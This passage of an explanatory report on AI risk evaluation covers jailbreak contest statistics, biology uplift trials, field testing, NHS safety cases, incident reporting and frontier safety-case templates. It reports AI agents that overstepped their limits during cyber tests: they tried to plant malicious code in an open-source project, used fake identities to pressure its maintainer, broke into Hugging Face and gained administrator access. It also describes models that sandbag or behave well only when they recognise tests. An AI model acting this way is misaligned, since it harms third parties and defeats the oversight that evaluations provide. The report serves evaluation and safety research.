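Gray Swan's public contests suggest that differences of this kind are large. The figures displayed with its November 2026 contest cover 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 participants achieved any. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, enough to make a break almost certain if every message had a 2.8% chance of success. For three-quarters of participants to fail at that rate, most of those who failed would have had to give up after about ten messages. Many probably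 did, but skill and the choice of target must also have mattered. The easiest model in the contest broke on 11.4% of attempts and the hardest on 0.3%.

Attempts are not independent either, because attackers learn and share what works, so one person's success can raise the next person's chance far above 5.7%. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks that succeeded in an earlier Gray Swan contest also worked on other models. He thinks benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks therefore create a false sense of security. But developers can block a method once they know about it, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers frequently disable the accounts of people they find engaging in criminal activity, so an attacker may not get fifty attempts.

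The 95% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a particular attacker could achieve. The single-attempt rates are more useful for comparing models that face the same attacks, though this comparison may also be slightly unfair. Gray Swan collects its attacks from contests, and a method that contestants developed against one company's model may work best on that company's later models.

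Human red-teamers can look for weaknesses that a fixed list misses, but their results are hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues say that the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access.

Breaking a model's safeguards does not necessarily lead to harm, because the help the model gives may be wrong, or the person who receives it may be unable to use it. Finding out how much a person could do with correct help requires a trial with people.

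### Novices at the computer

Researchers have run trials with people on biology tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), some novices could consult several leading language models, while a control group had only the internet. The novices with models did better on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, overall, the accuracy of novices with models was 4.16-fold higher than the control group's.

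The models often did even better alone. The main exception was a set of short-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. On many of the other tasks, the novices made the results worse, perhaps by asking the wrong question or rejecting good advice. A benchmark of the model alone would therefore overstate what these novices could achieve with it. It would be a better guide to what a model could do as an agent working without a person.

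### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory work also requires physical skills, which a model can describe but not perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether models help novices with such work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to language models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

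The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical guidance, and all had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

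The trial used the leading models of mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several from OpenAI, including o3 and GPT-4.5. It added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally screen for dangerous requests, were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% with models and 62.5% without). The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

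So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a further analysis, planned after the trial, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is reasonable evidence that those models did not triple novices' success rates, but its estimate is too imprecise to show that they made no difference.

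Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. In the cell-growing task, those who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

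The result seemed to support the view that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and cannot easily get from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a team from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested this explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

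They concentrated on one task, which began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original coding counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the laboratory work with a plan that could have succeeded. The success rate at that stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

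The 41% may overstate how well the average novice would do, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis suggests that a good part of the failure came from the models' advice rather than the participants' laboratory skill, and advice can improve much faster. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues had warned against using their own result as a worst-case estimate.

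The trial also left out stages of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish. A real project would therefore be harder than the trial. But a determined person could also get more help from models than the participants did, by practising with them for longer than eight weeks or by uploading pictures, which may help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. In the trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image.

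People with more training may gain more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that basic university training in biology helps people ask precise questions and judge the answers. In an article by one of the trial's authors, METR calls for trials with expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success on new research is difficult to define.

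### Trials and release dates

METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2. Staff and time were the larger obstacles. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

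METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each release. A developer could tighten a hosted model's safeguards if a later trial gave a bad result. This would not work for a model that people can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. METR also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

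*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger trial of a single model before release, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. After vetting, they had 527 usable red teams, which they divided among three groups in each field, balanced for experience with language models. An even division would put about 44 red teams in each group. If success is rare, comparing groups of that size can detect only large effects.

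### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in actual use. They say the gap exists because many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way people will use a general-purpose model.

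Medicine illustrates the second reason. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. In another, models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and their errors included unsafe medical advice. The two versions had similar benchmark scores, so a hospital choosing by score would have had no reason to prefer the safer one. Bengio and colleagues list field testing, which examines a system where people use it, as one way to find such problems.

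Models that recognise tests make the gap harder to measure. Suppose testers run 3,000 tests and see no failures, but the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 tests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, even a million clean results provide no such evidence. Testers usually do not know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they cannot correct for it.

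Ability scores can also be distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models in experiments have sometimes performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Hiding a dangerous skill and behaving well only under observation both make a model look safer than it is, so running ability and behavior tests together does not cancel the error.

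Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use. This is easiest for ordinary failures, where a hospital can replay real consultations, and hardest for the gravest dangers, because a test of whether a model will help make a weapon has to include a request that almost no real user makes. Trials with people may be less affected, since the model receives many weeks of untidy questions from someone trying to solve a practical problem. But the laboratory trial used harmless versions of the work, and a model that helps with those might still recognise and refuse the dangerous version.

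## Assessment in the place of use, and records of incidents

Tests before release leave out most of the setting in which a model is used, including the people who read its output and the institution that acts on it. A deployer can examine these directly by assessing the model where people use it. Records of later incidents can reveal what that assessment missed, if somebody keeps them.

### Three layers of evaluation

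In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating generative models at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model states falsehoods, and a human-interaction study tests whether readers believe them. At the systemic layer, researchers would look for wider effects, such as people losing trust in accurate news.

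A good result at one layer of assessment may not carry over to the next. In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, models tested alone usually identified the patient's condition, but members of the public who used the same models did no better than a control group.

Weidinger and colleagues add that a system's worse performance for some groups of users may be an early sign of unequal effects on society. Researchers can find such a gap within weeks, whereas effects on society take years to appear and usually have several causes. Human interaction is therefore the easiest layer to add to ordinary tests.

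### NIST's pilot with everyday tasks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this kind of assessment in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. In model testing, NIST gave an application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task and then answered questions about it. Each task was a proxy for a more serious danger.

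| Task | What the application had to do | Danger it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Respect the user's diet and preferences | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Plan a journey without inventing facts | Confident false statements |

Because the tasks were harmless, NIST could run the tests without handling real secrets. This also limits what the results can show, because a developer may have put much more effort into training a model to withhold weapon instructions than the ending of a television series. NIST (2025) counted an application as breaking a rule if it gave out prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so an application could not do well by refusing everything.

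*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring. Experts judged dialogues from all three kinds of test, and 51 red teamers and 19 field testers gave their own impressions. The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk that the application will not do its job reliably. They combined the answers in stages, mostly by averaging, and took the highest of the three test scores as the overall score. They published one example for each task. The columns below cover different applications doing different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

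| Test | Travel planner | TV summariser | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did much worse on scripted prompts than with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, that the model may have performed poorly on single automated prompts, or that the prompts may have been unlike real requests. The detailed scores count against the first explanation. The experts also judged the field dialogues, and they found much less risk in them on four of the five questions they answered for both kinds of test. For basic functioning, the risk score was 9.00 on the scripted prompts and 1.88 in the field dialogues. Some of the scripted prompts were odd, including one that asked for hamburgers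 and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from a small sample of scripted prompts. Taking the highest score is sensible when the aim is to find problems, but a buyer who saw only the 6.30 would not know that field testing had gone best.

Even the experts found it hard to say when an application had broken a rule. In answers collected without calibration, NIST reports 185 violations in 630 yes-or-no judgements (29%), plus 111 cases that the annotators could not decide. In the calibrated answers, it reports 49 violations in 267 judgements (18%).

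Greenberg and colleagues did not rank the applications, because their method does not yet measure the uncertainty in its scores. Across the pilot, they found more favourable than unfavourable judgements, and recurring complaints about unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules. With so few field testers, the pilot is better evidence that the three kinds of test can disagree than that any application was safe.

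NIST has since begun helping organisations design their own assessments. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST published in August, sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's goals. NIST says a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations followed in September. This approach suits general-purpose models because the organisation that deploys one knows what it will be used for.

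### Two safety cases for one note-taker

Health services in England have had standards for this kind of local assessment since 2009. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the hospital or other care provider that uses it. Each organisation has its own clinical safety officer, hazard log and safety case. The manufacturer argues that the product is safe for its intended use, and the hospital argues that it is safe when used with the hospital's staff, records and procedures. Concentric Health offers hospitals that use its software a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, in which the hospital's case is an addendum to the company's.

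The hospital note-taker in the earlier STPA example would fall under both standards. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to obtain the maker's safety case, write their own, and require users to approve each output before anyone acts on it. The hazards it lists include missing information, late notes, errors with regional accents, and clinicians trusting the software too much. The software might also record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. NHS England published a third version in July 2026.

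A hazard log lists each hazard with its causes, its possible effect on patients, the controls and the people responsible for them. It also records ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm before and after the controls are applied. The next table shows possible entries in the two logs for the stopped drug from the STPA example.

| Entry | Maker's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft lists a drug the patient has stopped taking | A nurse gives the drug because the signed note lists it |
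| Possible cause | The model confuses past and current treatment | The doctor signs without reading, or the clinic is noisy |
| Control | Show the recorded words beside each drug | Check the draft against current prescriptions |
| Evidence | Errors on test recordings | Monthly audits and incident reports |
| Residual risk | Rated for a typical user | Rated again for this hospital |

A model's maker and a hospital that uses it may reasonably rate the same risk differently. The maker can estimate how often the model's drafts contain a wrong drug, but only the hospital can find out how often its doctors catch the error at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

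The standards name two parties, the maker and the hospital, but a note-taking product often involves a third, the developer of the underlying model. The maker may know little more about that model than the hospital does. NHS England warns that generative models may introduce functions the maker did not intend, and that users can take a product beyond its purpose by typing their own instructions, such as asking it to suggest a diagnosis. A product sold for one purpose can therefore still behave like the general-purpose model inside it. A product that summarises consultations, rather than only transcribing them, usually counts as a medical device, which the maker must register with the regulator.

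NHS England runs a registry of suppliers of note-taking tools. The suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete, and it does not endorse any of them. A hospital that accepts a registry entry as proof of safety would repeat the mistake of the Nimrod safety case, in which paperwork replaced a search for hazards. Under the guidance, hospitals should collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the maker.

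According to the 2026 review, health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of the two standards, which date from 2018, until NHS England issues revised ones. This is so despite a change in the law in July 2025 that replaced the duty to have regard to such standards with a duty to comply. Another change in February 2026 made it possible to place the duty to comply on IT providers. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* is less exact, and tells developers that the work is legally required.

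NHS England says that the current clinical risk management standards do not adequately address AI, such as note-taking technology. The eleven focus groups it held in 2025 wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but found that compliance checks were insufficient and that monitoring after installation needed strengthening. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for note-taking technology during 2026 and 2027, but many hospitals have already had to write their first ones without a national model.

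### When the underlying model changes

A safety case describes a particular product, and both standards call for a new assessment when the product changes. If a maker switches to a new language model, it should revise its own case, and the hospital should then revise the local one. For example, Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) has sections on detecting changes and updating the safety documents. Changes are harder to detect in an AI note-taker than in older software, because the model usually runs on somebody else's computers and can change without the hospital receiving new software.

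NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and deal with new risks throughout the contract, "including at AI model update milestones". Concentric Health's template provides for a yearly review of the hospital's safety case. That schedule would leave gaps if a maker changed its model every few months and the hospital did not hear about it.

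Even a hospital that is told about an update still has to find out whether the notes have become worse. Suppose 1% of notes contained a serious error before the update and 2% do afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 4% risk of a false alarm, the hospital would have to check about 900 notes. At 20 notes a week, that takes most of a year, by which time the maker may have changed the model again.

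Running the same recordings through both versions is much quicker, because a clinician has to read only the passages where the two notes differ. This requires the maker to keep the old version available for a while, and the hospital to have permission to keep some recordings. Both are reasonable to ask for in the contract.

### A defined task and counted miles

A driverless taxi is easier to assess than a chatbot because it has one task and its owner knows how far it has driven. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that, by the company's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The result depends on which human crash rate is used, since rates vary between places and the police never hear about many minor crashes. But anyone can use figures to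 dispute that choice, which is rarely possible for a chatbot.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second such halt of the year, but kept running on city streets. The company says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

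The 82% figure and the ban can both be justified. An average over all roads says little about a small part of the driving. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers making the same trips would have had 2% of their injury crashes on freeways. If Waymo's cars had twice as many crashes as humans on freeways and 86% fewer elsewhere, their total would be

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.14 = 0.18

of the human total, which is still 82% fewer. A count of injury crashes also leaves out a car that drives into a work zone and happens to hit nobody. The regulator acted on a pattern of near misses with an obvious way of killing someone, and it would have been wrong to wait for the average to move.

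A distance of 270 million miles also leaves some uncertainty about the most serious crashes. By the 3/*n* rule, even a record with no deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, compared with a recent rate of about 1.2 for all American driving.

A hospital trust could make the same mistake with note-taking software that does well on average across its clinics. If the software does badly in the one clinic where most patients speak through an interpreter, the trust will find out only by counting that clinic's errors separately.

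### Incidents without a denominator

Nobody counts the uses of general-purpose models the way Waymo counts the miles its cars drive. The best-known public records of incidents start from news stories. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collect reports of harm and group those that describe the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents reported in the world's press.

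These collections are useful for hazard analysis. A company about to launch a homework tutor can look up what has gone wrong with other products for children, and one well-documented case is enough to put a hazard on its list. Rates are another matter, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone records

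Suppose a database holds 200 incidents from one year and 400 from the next, while use of the models triples. A newspaper might report that AI incidents doubled. If the share of incidents that gets recorded stayed the same, incidents per use fell by a third, but if that share halved because journalists lost interest, incidents per use rose by a third. Readers can't tell from the database which of these happened.

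Probably only a small share of incidents is recorded, and that share certainly varies by type. A car crash leaves visible damage, but a wrong sentence in a patient's record may show no sign that a model wrote it. Many people who lose money to a scam never learn whether the scammer used a model. Companies have little reason to publicise their own failures, and journalists prefer striking ones, so a chatbot's part in one death may get dozens of articles while thousands of small errors go unreported.

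### How nuclear plants report events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate a rate of unplanned emergency shutdowns because plant operators report both the number of shutdowns and the hours each reactor spent critical (sustaining a chain reaction). The commission expresses this rate per 7,000 critical hours, roughly a year's running. A reactor with two unplanned shutdowns in 8,400 critical hours scores 1.7, and a score above 3 brings extra scrutiny.

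The NRC also learns from events that hurt nobody. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island, who had not received a clear warning about the event, made the same mistake with far worse results. The Lewis group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse such precursors, and NRC staff have done so since 1979. They use a PRA of the plant to estimate the chance that a reported event would have led to core damage, and count the event as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million.

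AI investigators can collect near misses too, but they have no comparable way to score them. If a model gives someone a correct step towards a weapon, investigators estimating how close this came to an attack have to rely on the uncertain expert judgements that SaferAI and others have tried to collect.

### What AI developers have to report

The EU and California now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

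| | US nuclear plants | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they report | A long list of events, including shutdowns and safety-system failures | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | Hours for urgent events, 60 days for a written report | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
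| What the public sees | Most written reports | No general duty to publish | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
| Amount of use | Operating hours | Not required | Not required |

The largest difference is in what triggers a report. A nuclear operator must report the failure of a safety system even if it had no consequences, whereas the AI rules mostly require a report only after serious harm. If a model put the wrong drug in a patient's note and a pharmacist caught the error, no report would be required. From December 2027 the AI Act will also require makers of high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents, but again only after harm has occurred.

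Hospital staff have a better way to report a discovery like the pharmacist's. They can use their local incident system, which passes reports to a national NHS service for learning from safety events, and they can report concerns about a medical device to the regulator. NHS England asks hospitals to use both routes for AI note-takers. These reports would be far more useful if they included the model's version and the hospital published how many notes the model had produced.

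### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The institute said no harm resulted.

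The institute reported how many times it ran the challenge, so a rate can be calculated for this incident. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes it as finding 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs. That rate combines all the models tested and doesn't describe any one of them. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, gives the number of models as seven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so five models took none. The institute had also given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse, so neither the 8% nor any model's own rate applies to ordinary users.

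Anthropic has described four other incidents, in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

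All four cases found in the 9.2 million transcripts came from tests built by a single outside partner, so the useful denominator is the number of tests with the faulty connection, which could be far smaller. Models also tend to share mistakes with others from the same company, so a Claude model may be more likely than an independent reviewer to overlook bad conduct by another Claude model. The search is still much better evidence than a count of incidents that somebody happened to notice, because Anthropic decided where to look before it counted.

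### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the other major case that month. It announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI's models during internal tests. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a week after the announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

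Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and that the research model carried out most of the intrusion. Agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI's investigation concluded that the models had been trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, and found evidence that OpenAI's training may have unintentionally contributed to the behaviour.

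An assessment limited to released products would have missed the main cause of the incident. The safeguards for ordinary customers also mattered little, because the agents were working inside the developer's own systems. The developer was also the deployer, and the test environment was the deployment context that needed a hazard analysis.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the work, so they switched to an open model on their own machines. According to The Record, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis, although Axios reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. A nuclear operator with comparable warnings from a safety system would probably have had to file a report before anyone outside the plant was affected.

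California's law might not have required a report even after the intrusion. Most of its categories depend on death, physical injury or a catastrophe, and no one has reported that the intrusion caused any of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this covers an agent that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. The public learned of the intrusion when it did because Hugging Face chose to announce that it had been attacked.

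## Safety-case arguments written for general-purpose models

A hospital's safety case for a note-taking tool covers one product, one group of staff and every hazard the hospital can think of. A developer that releases a general-purpose model to the public cannot describe the model's users or their procedures that specifically. Researchers have proposed safety cases for such models since 2024. Most of the proposals limit the harms covered rather than the uses, so the developer argues only that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. A hospital that bought the model would still need its own evidence about the risk of the model recording the wrong drug in a patient's notes.

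### Writing a case for open-ended use

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and the conditions in which the case holds. A public chatbot has a very broad scope, and they consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. Developers of more capable models may therefore have to make safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

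The scope also needs to specify when the safety case expires. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for some further training and a year of expected improvement in the prompts and tools that people build around the model. Once the model improves beyond this allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

The objectives define "safe enough". In the same illustration, the model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of a catastrophe, thousands of deaths, and of an acceptable chance of one, 0.1% over the whole period of use. If that period is one year, the limit is 10,000 times looser. Neither figure is a recommendation, but the gap shows how much freedom a developer would have if it chose its own target.

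Clymer and colleagues start with everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, other software and the people who review flagged outputs. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent, justifies its assumptions about users and security, and divides the deployment into smaller systems. It then argues that no single system is likely to cause one of those outcomes, and that the systems are unlikely to cause one together. Combinations matter for a model that runs as millions of copies because all the copies can share a fault.

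The developer can use three main kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Safeguards:** the model could contribute to the harm, but measures around it prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on arguments further down this list as models improved. For much more advanced systems, they added another kind of argument, in which people defer to AI advisers they already have good reason to trust.

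### A template for arguing that a model cannot help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collaborated on it with the UK AI Security Institute. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template puts no number on "unacceptable", because nobody could measure such a risk reliably and a number would make the method look more rigorous than it is.

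For known kinds of attack, the developer argues that the model would not raise any attacker to a higher level of skill. Nobody can test for unknown kinds in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.

The argument about known attacks starts from threat scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a data analyst or engineer with little security knowledge has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model would not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues think it is enough to examine the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those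 is unlikely to help with harder ones.

That inference is doubtful because, in biology, people with some training may gain more from a model than novices do, and the same could be true of hacking. The definition of uplift also leaves out a model that lets apprentices attack ten times as many targets without becoming more skilled. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on the scale and frequency of attacks.

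Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so the template substitutes capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. A low score supports the top claim only if several other claims also hold, and each of those has its own evidence and defeaters (reasons that would undermine it).

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
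| The scenarios cover the easiest routes to serious harm | Risk analysis by outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The puzzles and pass marks reflect real attacks | Expert opinion, and trials with people of known skill | Testers under commercial pressure pick tasks the model does badly |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Extra training on worked solutions, and reviewed records of the tests | A hostile state has better training data than the testers |
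| The developer will deal with new kinds of attack in time | Plans for monitoring, revision and shutdown | Harm spreads too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw the model |

A developer can allow for some of these defeaters by setting the pass mark well below the apprentice's real level. Goemans and colleagues offer no remedy for a developer's reluctance to withdraw its product, but say that a full safety case would need one.

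Dividing attacks into known and unknown covers every possible attack, but for those the risk analysts failed to foresee, the argument depends on what the developer does in the future.

### Why better models weaken the argument

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* explains that confidence in an inability argument should fall as the model's test scores approach the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%. If the test is slightly too hard, or the threshold should have been 40%, the error could reverse the conclusion for a model that scores 45% but would hardly matter for one that scores 5%.

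Goemans and colleagues suggested Cybench as a source of puzzles, and the best Claude models' score on it roughly tripled during 2025. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. After that, no one could credibly argue that those models were unable to carry out a damaging attack.

The template also did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Every threat scenario in it begins with a human attacker, and Goemans and colleagues had described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative. Their safety case was meant to inform a release decision, but the agents in the intrusion broke out of an internal test.

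Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman found the same weakness while working on the company's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), he called the capability argument "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage and said that current models could already cause a decent amount of harm without monitoring.

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause harm has to rely on trust or on safeguards, such as those that several developers added against biological misuse in 2025. An argument based on safeguards has to account for people who try many times to get around them and share what works. The AI Security Institute says such an argument usually still needs some claim of inability, for example that the model could not deliberately cause the harm by itself.

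Trust is hard to establish because tests can easily miss rare failures that heavy use would expose. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that an unusual context might cause a model to depart from its normal behaviour.

### Five good claims and one doubtful conclusion

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and admit that real developers would be more confident of some than of others. Small doubts add up quickly. If a conclusion needs five independent claims, and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is

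0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of calculation to one part of the cyber template, the developer's claim that it could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within another five and shut the model down within one more. For illustration, they gave these steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. The argument also needs four linking assumptions, such as that the evidence supports the claim it is attached to. Allowing for doubt about these assumptions lowered the result to 20%.

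To be 95% confident in this small part of the case, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. Barrett and colleagues think reaching that level would be extremely difficult, and the events of July 2026 support them. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, which is hard to reconcile with near-certain detection within a day.

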